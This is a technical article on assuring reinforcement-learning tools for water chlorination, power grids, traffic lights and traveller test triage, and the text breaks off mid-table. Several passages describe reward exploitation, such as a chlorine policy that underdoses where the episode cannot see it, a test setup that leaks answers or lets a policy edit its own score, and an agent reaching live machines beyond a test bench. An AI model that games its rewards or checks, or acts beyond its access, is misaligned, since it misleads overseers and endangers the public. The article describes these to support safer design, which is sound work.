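# Safety assurance of reinforcement-learning decision tools in critical infrastructure and biosecurity

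## Control policies, triage policies and what it means to assure them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) lists applications to batch reactors, control loops that hold a temperature or concentration steady, production scheduling and supply chains. RL can also rank cases when only some can be examined, such as travellers for infection testing. Safety assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that such a tool will not cause unacceptable harm when an institution uses it. A high reward is not enough to show this, because the designers wrote the reward formula and may have left out something important.

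### States, rewards and limits

A water plant illustrates the parts of an RL problem. The *state* is the condition of the process at one moment, including the flow, the temperature and the chlorine level in every pipe. The *observation* is what the sensors report, usually only part of the state. An *action* is whatever the software can set, here the chlorine dose. After each action, the process moves to a new state, partly by chance, and a formula calculates the *reward* for that step. An *episode* is a series of steps with a start and an end, such as the 288 five-minute steps in a day.

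A *policy* is the trained rule that maps what the system observes to an action. Bloor and colleagues point out that RL searches for such a rule, not just for a good sequence of actions. A policy can therefore respond to a burst main, unlike a dosing timetable set the night before.

During training, the software acts repeatedly, and the algorithm records the rewards that follow and adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This takes many steps. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, trained one chlorine controller with a standard RL algorithm for 2.71 million steps, which at five minutes a step is almost 26 years of operation. Nobody can train for that long on a live network, so developers use a simulator.

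For the mathematics, write $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, $r$ for the reward, $\pi$ for the policy, and $f$ for the way the process moves from one state to the next. The *expected return* is the total reward over an episode of $T$ steps, averaged over chance:

$$J_r(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Ordinary RL searches for the policy with the largest expected return. (Where an episode has no fixed end, designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that the sum stays finite.) Constrained RL adds a second formula, $c$, which charges a cost for whatever the designers want to limit, such as a step with chlorine outside its permitted band. The expected cost $J_c$ has the same form as $J_r$, with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem becomes

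$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi, f^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit and $f^*$ is the behaviour of the real process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat this as the standard formulation of safe RL. A common way to solve it is to put a price on the cost. The algorithm maximises reward minus price times cost, raises the price while the policy overshoots the limit, and lowers it when there is slack.

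*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both reward and cost under the true dynamics $f^*$, which it takes to be unknown. A developer with a simulator can only check the limit under a model, so a policy may respect the limit in simulation and break it on the plant. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a known set of equations, such as chlorine decaying a little faster today, from uncertainty about whether the equations are right. Randomly varying the simulator's parameters helps with the first kind but not the second.

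A limit on expected cost also fails to distinguish frequent short violations from rare long ones. Suppose the limit is an average of one five-minute step per day outside the chlorine band. One controller leaves the band for one step every day. Another stays within it for 99 days, then leaves it for 100 consecutive steps, more than eight hours, on the hundredth. Both have the same expected cost and satisfy the constraint, though no water utility would regard them as equally safe. Bloor and colleagues call limits in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems" and instead require the state to stay within bounds with high probability at each step. Even a 99.9% probability per step allows about 105 bad steps a year at five-minute intervals. The strictest version forbids any violation at any step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard limits are difficult to learn and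 that engineers often enforce them with a filter outside the policy.

### A chlorine dose and a border test

A *control policy* repeatedly adjusts a physical process, for example by changing a dose or the position of a valve or switch. A *triage policy* decides which cases are first to get scarce resources such as tests, inspections or expert review. One invented example of each is enough for most purposes.

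The control example is a controller that sets the chlorine dose at a drinking-water plant. According to *How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?* (2020), US utilities must keep a detectable chlorine residual throughout their networks, and many states set a stricter numerical minimum. This is hardest at the far end of the network, where the water is oldest and chlorine has had the most time to decay. Overdosing is not a solution, because chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products. Monsia and colleagues cite work that correlates high levels of these by-products with bladder, liver and colon cancers, among other illnesses.

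Every five minutes the controller receives the flow, the water temperature, the chlorine residual at the plant outlet and at a few points in the network, and its last dose, then sets the next dose. Its reward falls as the residual moves away from a target and as the plant uses more chlorine, and it incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which any sensor reads outside the permitted band. The worst outcome is a low dose while pathogens are entering the supply, because people could fall ill across the town before anyone connects the cases.

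Monsia and colleagues built a similar controller in simulation. It doses chlorine at five booster stations inside the network rather than at the plant, using 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters. They left infection risk out of the training objectives because contamination occurs at random, and measured it only at the end. The RL controller's training collapsed, and it learned to inject almost no chlorine. It still scored 0.114 on violations of the chlorine band (lower is better), against 0.463 for the controller the team favoured, which was trained with an evolutionary method instead of RL. It also used far less chlorine. But its infection risk was 5.160, the same as with a constant trickle of chlorine, while the favoured controller's was 3.627. Anyone who read only the scores for chlorine bounds and cost would have picked the controller that did almost nothing about contamination. The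 comparison rests on a single three-day scenario, so the sizes of these gaps mean little, but the same mistake can arise wherever controllers are chosen on scores that leave out an important risk.

The triage example is an allocator that assigns 1,000 daily tests among 10,000 arriving travellers. Each morning it receives the passenger list, with each traveller's origin and route, and recent test results by origin, then selects whom to test. A step is one day, and an episode might be a three-month season. The reward is the number of infections found. The budget is a constraint that is easy to enforce, because the software stops at 1,000 tests. A minimum share of tests for every origin would be harder to reconcile with the reward.

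Suppose 50 of the 10,000 travellers are infected and the test is perfect. Random selection finds five of them on an average day. An allocator that doubles the hit rate finds ten and misses forty. A very good triage policy therefore still misses most infected travellers, so it makes sense to compare it with the rule it replaces. The worst outcome here is that a dangerous new strain arrives from a place whose travellers the allocator no longer selects for testing. The agency would not see this in its records, because it learns outcomes only for the people it tests, a gap known as selective labels.

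Control and triage policies pose different assurance problems. The chlorine dose changes the water that the next readings measure, and a control policy like this can do harm within hours through a single physical variable, but a separate instrument can check the concentration and stop the pump. A triage policy does harm by omission, possibly for months, while every device works correctly, and no instrument counts the infected travellers who were never swabbed.

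### Who acts, and whether learning has stopped

The *level of authority* is how far the tool acts by itself. Under *advice only*, the chlorine software displays a suggested dose and the operator sets the pump. Under *action after human approval*, the software prepares the change and waits for the operator to accept it. Under *direct action*, it changes the pump setting by itself. At the same three levels, the allocator suggests a list of travellers to swab, prepares a list for an officer to sign, or sends travellers straight to the swabbing booth.

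The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a similar scale in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, with five levels from no AI to full autonomy. Its "collaboration" level, where a human vets and carries out what the algorithm recommends, is the closest match for both action after approval and advice that bears on plant safety. Direct action covers two levels, one with human oversight and one without. According to the plan, higher levels may require closer regulatory scrutiny.

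Reactor protection systems already act without a human, tripping the reactor when a measurement crosses a preset limit. The NRC calls this automation because engineers wrote the rule in advance. In an autonomous system, training determines when the system acts and what it does, and nobody can look up the rule in a manual.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, urges caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises owners to limit such control unless a human is in the loop. The protection a human adds depends on the job. Approving a dose every five minutes, for example, requires 288 approvals a day. CISA also warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode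 the manual skills operators need when the system fails.

Apart from authority, it matters whether the policy still changes. Developers can *freeze* a policy after training, so that the rule in use next year is the rule they tested. Or they can let it keep learning in use, in which case the test results describe an earlier version of the policy. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) notes that the program that runs tomorrow may make different choices from the one running today.

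The argument for continued learning is that it can improve performance. Bloor and colleagues describe a bioprocess controller that Petsagkourakis and colleagues first trained on an approximate model and then trained further online, so that it adapted to the true dynamics of the plant. It outperformed nonlinear model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead with an explicit model. But continued learning also adds to what the developer must prove. Bragg and Habli propose an outline argument in which the developer must show that each change to the policy introduces no new hazardous behaviour, and that the system can move safely to a fail-safe state when no safe change is available. They do not specify what evidence would support either claim. A compromise is to retrain the policy offline, test it and release it as a new frozen version.

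A frozen rule may still be applied in conditions that its training never covered, for example after a plant switches to a different river or an airline opens a new route.

### Why assurance attaches to a use

Engineers have an older vocabulary for the equipment side of this. *Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on such systems operating correctly, and CISA gives the delivery of chemical agents as one example. Both terms apply to the chlorine controller. Its *safety function* would be a separate cut-off used only to stop the chlorine pump at a dangerous concentration, and engineers grade it by safety integrity level, a band of tolerated failure rates. This vocabulary fits the test allocator badly because the allocator controls no equipment and can fail while every machine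 around it operates correctly.

The *operating envelope* of either tool is the stated range of conditions in which the institution may use it. For the controller, this might be a range of flow and water temperature with all sensors live; for the allocator, it might be complete passenger data and laboratory results no more than two days old. The *fallback* is the conventional controller or manual procedure that takes over when staff reject the tool or switch it off. For the allocator, this could be as simple as random selection. CISA advises owners to set thresholds in advance for returning to a system without AI.

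A *safety case* combines these pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), takes its definition from a defence standard, under which the case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The most important part of this definition is that it limits the claim to a particular application and environment. The guidance also calls for evidence that the people in key roles were competent and that the organisation ran its safety management system as defined, which testing a neural network cannot provide.

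Bragg and Habli argue that safety is an attribute of the components, the environment and the associated hazards taken together. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated delivery vehicle must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, because a hazard study found that around 20 steps of exposure could seriously endanger the goods on board. If the goods were more fragile, the limit would have to be lower, and the same policy might no longer be safe.

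The same goes for the chlorine controller. Suppose a plant has a large storage tank, which dilutes a bad dose over several hours, and an operator on duty all night. Its safety case can rely on both. A second plant that runs the same software but pumps straight into the mains, with nobody on site after six, has neither safeguard. It needs its own safety case, and it may not be possible to make one.

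People who build and regulate these tools disagree about what an assurance case should mainly rest on. Some would protect the process from the policy, using limits and separate safety functions that hold however badly the policy behaves. Others would argue that the policy itself behaves acceptably within its operating envelope, using evidence from its requirements, training and testing. A third group would trial the tool in the workflow and judge it by the results when the institution's own staff use it on real cases.

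## How a toy demonstration differs from a deployed system

All three groups usually start from a policy that scored well in a simulator. The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and how it behaves on the real system. Developers rarely get to measure it. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed RL for networks of sensors and switches and found that most studies test only in simulation. In one study, researchers used ten years of weather data to train a controller for a building's heating, lighting, blinds and windows, but never ran it in a building because a suitable one was hard to get.

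### Inside a small training environment

Power grids have some of the most carefully built public training environments. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of them based on a simulator from RTE, France's transmission grid operator. The smallest grid, bus14, has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads (points where customers draw power). The policy has to keep the grid running for a simulated month in five-minute steps. The simulation ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes disconnected.

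At each step the policy receives accurate, timely readings of every generator's output, the demand at every load and the loading of each line, along with the correct dates of planned maintenance. In the version that matters most to operators, an action changes the route power takes by switching a line on or off or by moving a piece of equipment from one busbar to another within a substation. The full set has 209 actions. The easiest level offers only 50, which the team chose by simulating the full set and keeping the actions that let the grid last longest.

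The reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The first term increases with each step that the grid keeps operating, and the second increases with spare capacity on the lines. The third penalizes lost energy and changes to the generators' schedules.

The main score is the survival rate, the fraction of the month for which the grid keeps running. On the easiest level of bus14, a widely used RL algorithm called PPO reached 0.74 by itself and 0.99 with help from a hand-written rule. Even a score of 0.99 can mean that the grid collapses halfway through one month in every fifty, which is a blackout about every four years.

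The score comes from the last 500 training episodes, so it does not measure how well the policy performs on unseen months. Bus14 also has planned maintenance but no unexpected line failures. On the larger grids with unexpected failures, no algorithm scored above 0.29 at the easiest level, even with the rules.

### What grid operators added

Staff of RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz are among the authors, and several features come from how control rooms work. Operators leave a healthy grid alone, so one rule makes the software do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. This rule raised PPO from 0.74 to 0.99 and DQN, another standard algorithm, from 0.07 to 0.86. A second rule restores the grid's original layout after the danger has passed, one substation at a time, as operators do. Much of the good performance on bus14 therefore comes from hand-written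 rules.

Marchesini and colleagues also turned the operators' limits into two formal constraints, one on unmet demand and disconnected areas and the other on overloaded lines. They then tried constrained RL, using the adjustable penalty on violations described earlier. It performed poorly even on bus14, and its overloads were worse than those of policies trained without constraints. They suspect that the constraints made the whole problem harder to learn.

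*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, splits each grid among several learning agents. It groups well-connected substations into zones, much as operators draw their own control zones, and an agent may see only its own zone. This benchmark does have a separate test, on two years of data. On bus14, the best multi-agent method survived 79% of the time on average, against 18% for a policy that never acts. With the constraint against unmet demand and disconnected areas, survival fell to 19%, hardly better than doing nothing.

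The do-nothing rule helped a single agent a lot, but it lowered average survival to about 20% when several agents had to coordinate. Marchesini and colleagues think it took away the agents' chances to practise joint moves. Operator knowledge that helps one design can therefore harm another. Adjusting generator output was easier than rerouting power. On the 118-substation grid, where an episode lasts a week, PPO survived 67% of the time, compared with 29% for doing nothing.

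RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR both acknowledge that their simulations leave out features of real grids. The demand and generation data are synthetic, and the largest simulated grid has 118 substations, while real grids can have thousands. Real operators must also keep the grid able to withstand the loss of any single component, a requirement called N-1 security. The simulator tests this only by disconnecting lines at random, so a policy can score well without facing a failure that would bring the grid down. In RL2Grid, a line left overloaded disconnects, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent lines from overheating. MARL2Grid-TR omits very fast electrical events and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment, and its ethics statement says that agents trained on it are "not directly deployable in operational power grids".

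### What a real site adds

Four things can differ between a simulator and a site. Sensors may report the state differently, the equipment may not carry out the action the policy requested, the process may respond differently, and the institution may want something the reward leaves out. In symbols, let $h$ turn the state into an observation and $g$ turn the requested action into the executed one:

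$$o_t = h(s_t), \qquad \tilde{a}_t = g(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \tilde{a}_t), \qquad r_t = r(s_t, \tilde{a}_t)$$

where $f$ includes an element of chance. A simulator has its own version of $h$, $g$, $f$ and $r$, and a gap opens wherever one of them differs from the site's.

At the chlorine plant, a dirty probe reads low, so the controller overdoses. A dosing pump may ignore any change smaller than its minimum setting. In a warm summer, chlorine decays faster than in any training run. The allocator faces similar problems, such as a passenger list that arrives after the first flight has landed, or an officer with nobody free to take a swab.

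Sensors often fail. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway traffic detectors in which a quarter delivered no data and the others lost 29% of their readings on average. A policy trained only on complete readings may behave strangely when a detector sticks at zero.

Other differences are harder to put into a formula. In a deployed system, people act on the same process as the controller. Suppose a night operator raises the chlorine by hand after a complaint about the water. The controller detects the higher residual and lowers the dose, though neither has made an obvious mistake. Demand also changes when a housing estate opens or an airline drops a route. Older control software may round the dose to one decimal place or drop a command that arrives while it is busy. Rare faults are a particular problem because a simulator contains only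 the faults somebody thought of, and those probably don't include a burst main and a failed probe in the same hour.

Finally, somebody at a real site is answerable for the result. The manager of the water plant has to explain a bad dose to the regulator and the town, so the tool needs a record of its inputs and actions, a way to switch it off, and staff who know when to do so. A training environment needs none of these, and adding them would not improve a policy's score.

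### How much performance the gap costs

Al Rafi and colleagues measured the loss from each kind of gap separately, for RL policies that control traffic lights. They used ten road networks based on five places in the United States, Germany and China, with between 1 and 16 signals. Each policy trained in one traffic simulator, and a second simulator played the part of the real world. The team first calibrated the two so that a policy's average travel time differed by no more than about 19 seconds between them. Then they introduced one mismatch at a time and ran the trained policy unchanged. The loss is

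$$\Delta = m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{sim}}$$

where $m$ is the average travel time, so a positive $\Delta$ means that drivers took longer than in training. For the reward gap the team used a different measure, the shortfall against a policy trained directly on the true objective.

| Gap | What the team changed | Loss when the policy ran unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy readings, dead detectors, detectors with a short range | From 4 to 2,381 seconds with DQN; short range had the largest median of the three, dead detectors the smallest |
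| Action: delay | Signals changed 20 to 60 seconds after the request | The largest median of all |
| Action: forbidden changes | Real signal rules blocked some requests | Among the smallest medians |
| Transition | Slower acceleration and different braking, as with rain, snow or loaded vehicles | Between delay and forbidden changes |
| Reward | Emissions, near-collisions or fairness counted after training | A shortfall in every case |

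The effect of limiting detector range varied widely between junctions. One junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, had an average travel time of 118 seconds in training. When its detectors could register only vehicles within 100 metres of the stop line, the average rose to 2,333 seconds. Only 81 vehicles completed their trips in an hour, compared with about 1,370 under a working controller. The same limit added six seconds to the average at a junction in Ingolstadt. Real video detectors have an even shorter range, of roughly 60 metres.

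These numbers come from a single random seed, and some seem to be due to chance. On the three-signal network in Bullhead City, the loss was 1,951 seconds with a 50-metre range, 260 with 20 metres and 1,521 with 10 metres, but a junction is unlikely to do better with 20 metres than with 50. The ranking of gaps is more reliable than any single figure because it pools many networks and settings. However, it is based on losses between two simulators, mostly with one mismatch at a time, whereas a real site has all the mismatches at once.

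For a physical test, Zhou and colleagues built a platform from two computers and less than 400 US dollars' worth of other parts. The software plays Atari games on a separate machine, using a camera pointed at the screen and hardware that presses the keys. An agent trained in simulation lost 1,160% relative to human-level performance when it moved to this set-up. A loss above 100% presumably means that the agent had scored many times the human level in simulation, so the size of the loss is not very informative. The game is software in both cases, so most of the loss probably arose between the screen and the policy, or between the policy and the keys, which a simulated game leaves out. An agent trained directly on the hardware reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps.

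### Better simulators and randomised training

Many developers would reply that none of these differences is permanent. They can build a more accurate simulator, or use *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator at random during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. To prepare a policy for detector faults, Al Rafi and colleagues gave each training episode a different noise level, detector range and failure rate.

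Randomised training cut the loss at the Bullhead City junction from 2,216 seconds to 21, but raised it at the Ingolstadt junction from 6 seconds to 124. When detectors were limited to 100 metres, randomised training helped DQN on six of the ten networks and hurt it on the other four. The developer of a real controller would not know in advance whether it would help or hurt at their site.

It is worth comparing these results with controllers that do not learn at all. One was a fixed timer, which changes the lights every 30 seconds and uses no detectors. The other, MaxPressure, gives green to the movement with the largest difference between the queues upstream and downstream. These are average travel times in seconds on four of the networks, with the 100-metre limit in place for all but the first column:

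| Network | DQN in its training simulator | DQN unchanged | DQN with randomised training | Fixed timer | MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 118 | 2,333 | 139 | 183 | 123 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 signal | 30 | 36 | 154 | 54 | 49 |
| Tempe, 16 signals | 76 | 215 | 211 | 133 | 223 |
| Hangzhou, 16 signals | 355 | 951 | 1,067 | 559 | 394 |

The fixed timer beat the unchanged policy on six of the ten networks, and it also beat the policy with randomised training on six. A crude controller can be the better choice because it has less that site conditions can disrupt. This is also a good reason to keep the conventional controller as a fallback.

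The countermeasures that worked best usually estimated what had changed. When signals responded late, the successful methods predicted what the traffic would look like by the time the signal change took effect. They removed most of the loss, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds when the real one was up to 60. A policy that was only trained with the delay recovered far less. For faulty detectors, a method that reconstructs the true reading had the lowest median loss. With the 100-metre limit, it helped DQN on eight of ten networks, while randomised training helped on six. But for changed driving behaviour, estimating the new parameters did about as well as randomising over them.

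The size of a gap does not reliably predict how easily it can be closed. Delay did the most damage but was among the easiest faults to correct. Dead detectors did the least damage of the observation faults, yet on many networks even the best countermeasure performed worse than leaving the policy unchanged. For the chlorine controller, this suggests that a known six-hour delay in the pipes may be less troublesome than a probe that fails occasionally.

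Some of the countermeasures also need access to the real system. Two of those for changed driving behaviour used 100 hour-long runs in the stand-in for reality while the policy was still learning. On a water network with day-long episodes, the same number of runs would mean dosing people's water with an unfinished policy for 100 days. Except for the reward gap, the published scores for the countermeasures are averages over the five versions of each policy that performed best in that same stand-in. A utility could select versions this way only by first trying the bad ones on its customers.

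A more accurate simulator helps with faults that engineers understand well enough to model, but it cannot determine the right objective for the plant. Training may also produce a policy that exploits errors in the reward function that nobody noticed while writing it.

### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

*Reward exploitation* means that a policy earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. This requires no intent to cheat, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, even when the score results from a mistake in the reward formula or the set-up.

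Here is how it could happen with the chlorine controller. Suppose water takes 12 hours to travel from the plant to the farthest sensor, and on the way its chlorine falls from 0.8 milligrams per litre (mg/L) to 0.3. The permitted band is 0.2 to 1.0 mg/L at every sensor. Training episodes run from midnight to midnight, and each begins with properly dosed water in the pipes. The reward at each five-minute step is

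$$r_t = -\,|x_t - 0.3| - 0.1\,u_t$$

where $x_t$ is the residual at the farthest sensor and $u_t$ is the concentration leaving the plant, both in mg/L. The first term keeps the far end on target and the second discourages waste.

A sensible policy holds the concentration $u_t$ at 0.8 all day. The far end stays at 0.3, so the policy loses 0.08 per step and finishes with a total reward of $288 \times (-0.08) = -23.0$. A second policy does the same until noon, then halves the concentration to 0.4. Water that leaves the plant after noon reaches the far end after midnight, when the episode is over. The far sensor therefore reads 0.3 all day, a sensor halfway along never falls below about 0.24, and no step breaks the limits. The second policy's total is $144 \times (-0.08) + 144 \times (-0.04) = -17.3$, so training favours it. It does not need a clock, because the daily pattern of water use distinguishes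 morning from afternoon.

The real network does not reset at midnight. If the policy repeats this routine, half-strength water reaches the far end every morning, and the residual there stays at 0.15, below the limit, for 12 hours a day. A single two-day simulation would reveal the fault, but another 10,000 simulated days would not if they all started fresh and ended at midnight.

While designing their own benchmark for traffic controllers, Al Rafi and colleagues found that their fairness measure scored a gridlocked policy better than one that was actually fair. They had defined unfairness as the largest difference in the number of vehicles served between approaches with waiting traffic. A junction that lets through 620 vehicles from the north and 580 from the east has a difference of 40, while a gridlocked junction that lets through almost none from either side has a difference close to zero.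 The team kept the measure but added a penalty for waiting time, which is enormous in gridlock.

The exploit was noticed because gridlock is easy to recognise. An allocator that chooses which travellers to test could exploit its reward less visibly. If the reward counts positive tests, and some recovered travellers still test positive for weeks, the allocator can raise its score by selecting people who are no longer infectious. Its hit rate would look excellent, and the agency might take months to notice that the infections it found were all old.

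### Keeping the test bench away from the plant

An RL agent learns partly by trying bad actions, so developers need a place where bad actions do no harm. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a policy that does not account for how long a circuit breaker takes to open or close. If it switches several breakers in quick succession, it can cause a short circuit and possibly a fire or a shutdown of the whole system. They chose video games for their platform partly because the worst outcome in a game is a low score.

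A test bench can become connected to a live system when engineers, wanting realistic data, let it read from the plant's measurement database. If the account they use can also write new settings, or if somebody copies the real pump's address into a configuration file, an experimental dose can reach the water mains. The policy cannot distinguish the real pump from a simulated one, and a "simulation" label on the screen does not block valid commands.

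This matters more when the software under test is a general-purpose AI agent that can run commands and use a network. The chlorine policy can only output a dose, but an agent with a command line can reach any machine that its connection and passwords allow, including ones the testers forgot about. Telling the agent that the exercise is a test may even make things worse by giving it a reason to treat a real machine as part of the exercise.

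The test environment also needs to be separate from the answers. Suppose the allocator's test environment can query the laboratory's database, which already holds the results for the day being tested. A policy could then look up which travellers tested positive and achieve a perfect hit rate without any skill at predicting results. Similarly, if the software under test can edit a file that holds its score, it could raise the score without performing any better.

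For the chlorine plant, a sound arrangement would copy readings to the bench through a one-way link and give the bench no account that can change a plant setting. Before training starts, an engineer should try to send a harmless command from the bench to the plant and confirm that it fails. The engineer should repeat the check after every change to the network, because a repair or upgrade can easily open a route that was closed before.

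## Protecting the process from the policy

A safety case gives a component credit if it relies on that component to prevent an accident. To protect the process from the policy, engineers give the policy no credit. They assume it may command any dose at any moment and rely on separate, simpler equipment to keep the water safe. If that equipment works, nobody has to explain the neural network or measure its simulation gap, and developers can retrain the network without redoing the safety case.

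Military aviation has a working precedent. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9g in 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system reacts to the aircraft's path towards the ground regardless of the cause, so the same design could guard against a bad neural network.

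Process plants already give ordinary controllers little credit for reducing risk, so giving an RL policy none would be a small change. The main standard for their safety equipment is IEC 61511, which applies the general standard IEC 61508 to the process industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which a 2016 edition has since replaced. Under the 2003 edition, a plant may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the control system also serves as a layer of protection, the plant may claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for it.

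### How engineers specify a safety function

Engineers first list the hazards and decide how much each layer of protection must reduce the risk. They then write a specification for each safety function. For a chlorine cut-off, IEC 61511 would require the specification to define the safe state, the reading that triggers the cut-off, the time allowed to reach the safe state, and the expected source and frequency of demands. It must also set the interval between tests, the reset procedure, and the highest acceptable rate of false trips. After a trip, the process normally stays in the safe state until somebody resets it. Staff also need a manual stop that bypasses the cut-off's own logic.

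If the control system does not meet the standard, the cut-off has to be separate enough that a control fault cannot disable it. The standard also restricts shared sensors. If the controller and the cut-off use the same probe, one fault can both cause an overdose and prevent the cut-off from detecting it.

The required reliability depends on how often the process needs the function. For rare demands, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula

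$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{H}{D}$$

where $\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}$ is the average probability that the function fails when needed, $H$ is the tolerable rate of accidents and $D$ is the rate of demands. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the boundary for rare demands at one a year. Above that, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table combines the bands for functions that act on demand, from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), with those for frequent or continuous use, from the instrument maker PR electronics.

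| SIL | Acts on demand: average probability of failure | Equivalent risk reduction | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 10 to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

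Suppose the chlorine plant needs its cut-off once every two years, and the tolerable rate of dangerous overdoses is one in 1,000 years. The cut-off can then fail on at most 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of demands, which is SIL 2. A single device that staff test once a year would meet this limit if it broke about once in 250 years, because a fault would stay hidden for six months on average.

However, this calculation gives the policy some credit, because it assumes that the policy causes a demand only every two years. If a retrained policy requests a dangerous dose every week, almost any fault in the cut-off will lead to an overdose within days. The town can then expect an overdose every 250 years instead of every 1,000, with the same equipment. To give the policy no credit, engineers have to use the right-hand column, for which IEC 61511 leaves the demand rate and the test interval out of the calculation.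 The cut-off can then have at most about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1,000 years.

The 61508 Association also shows how much these figures depend on assumptions. In its example, a safety function closes a pipeline when at least two of three pressure sensors read too high. Closing either of two valves is enough. The first calculation gives a risk reduction of 777. A larger allowance for sensors failing together, for example because of the same blockage, lowers it to 717. Allowing for faults that the yearly tests miss lowers it to 295. All three results are within SIL 2. In the last calculation, the valves account for about 80% of the failure probability and the electronic logic for less than 0.1%. The calculation covers only random hardware faults, so it would not include a trip limit that somebody set too high.

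### The monitor, the switching rule and the fallback

A safety function usually waits for a limit to be crossed and then shuts something down. A shield acts earlier and lets the process carry on. At each step, a monitor reads the state and the policy's requested action and predicts what would happen next. A switching rule then either passes the action on or uses the fallback's action instead. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the one-step form of this rule, which engineers call Simplex. In the notation used earlier, it is

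$$\tilde{a}_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } \hat{f}(s_t, a_t) \in C \\ b(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the requested action, $\tilde{a}_t$ the executed one, $\hat{f}$ the shield's own model of the process, $b$ the fallback and $C$ the safe set.

A state belongs in the safe set only if the fallback can keep the process within its limits from then on, so the set excludes some states that break no limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. If the process starts in a safe state, every step either leads to another safe state or hands control to a fallback that can keep the process within its limits. This argument does not depend on the quality of the policy, but it does require an accurate model, correct sensor readings and a working fallback.

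Real equipment also takes time to respond, so *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) switches to the fallback at an inner boundary, before the process reaches the edge of the safe set. This allows for delays in sampling, computation, communication and the actuators. The fallback must bring the process back inside the inner boundary before the learned policy regains control.

A *control barrier function* is a less abrupt alternative to switching. It gives each state a safety margin $B(s)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and each action must satisfy

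$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,B(s_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, one step can use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin. Of the actions that meet this condition, the filter executes the one closest to the policy's proposed action. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear process with limited actuators as an open problem. The search for the closest action may also fail to finish in time, or no action may qualify.

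### Protecting the chlorine dose

The chlorine controller could have four protections. All the figures are invented and are based on the assumption that a dose of 0.8 mg/L produces 0.8 mg/L at the plant outlet.

| Protection | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dose limit | Keep the dose between 0.55 and 0.95 mg/L, calculated from pump speed and water flow |
| Rate limit | Change the dose by no more than 0.05 mg/L per five-minute step |
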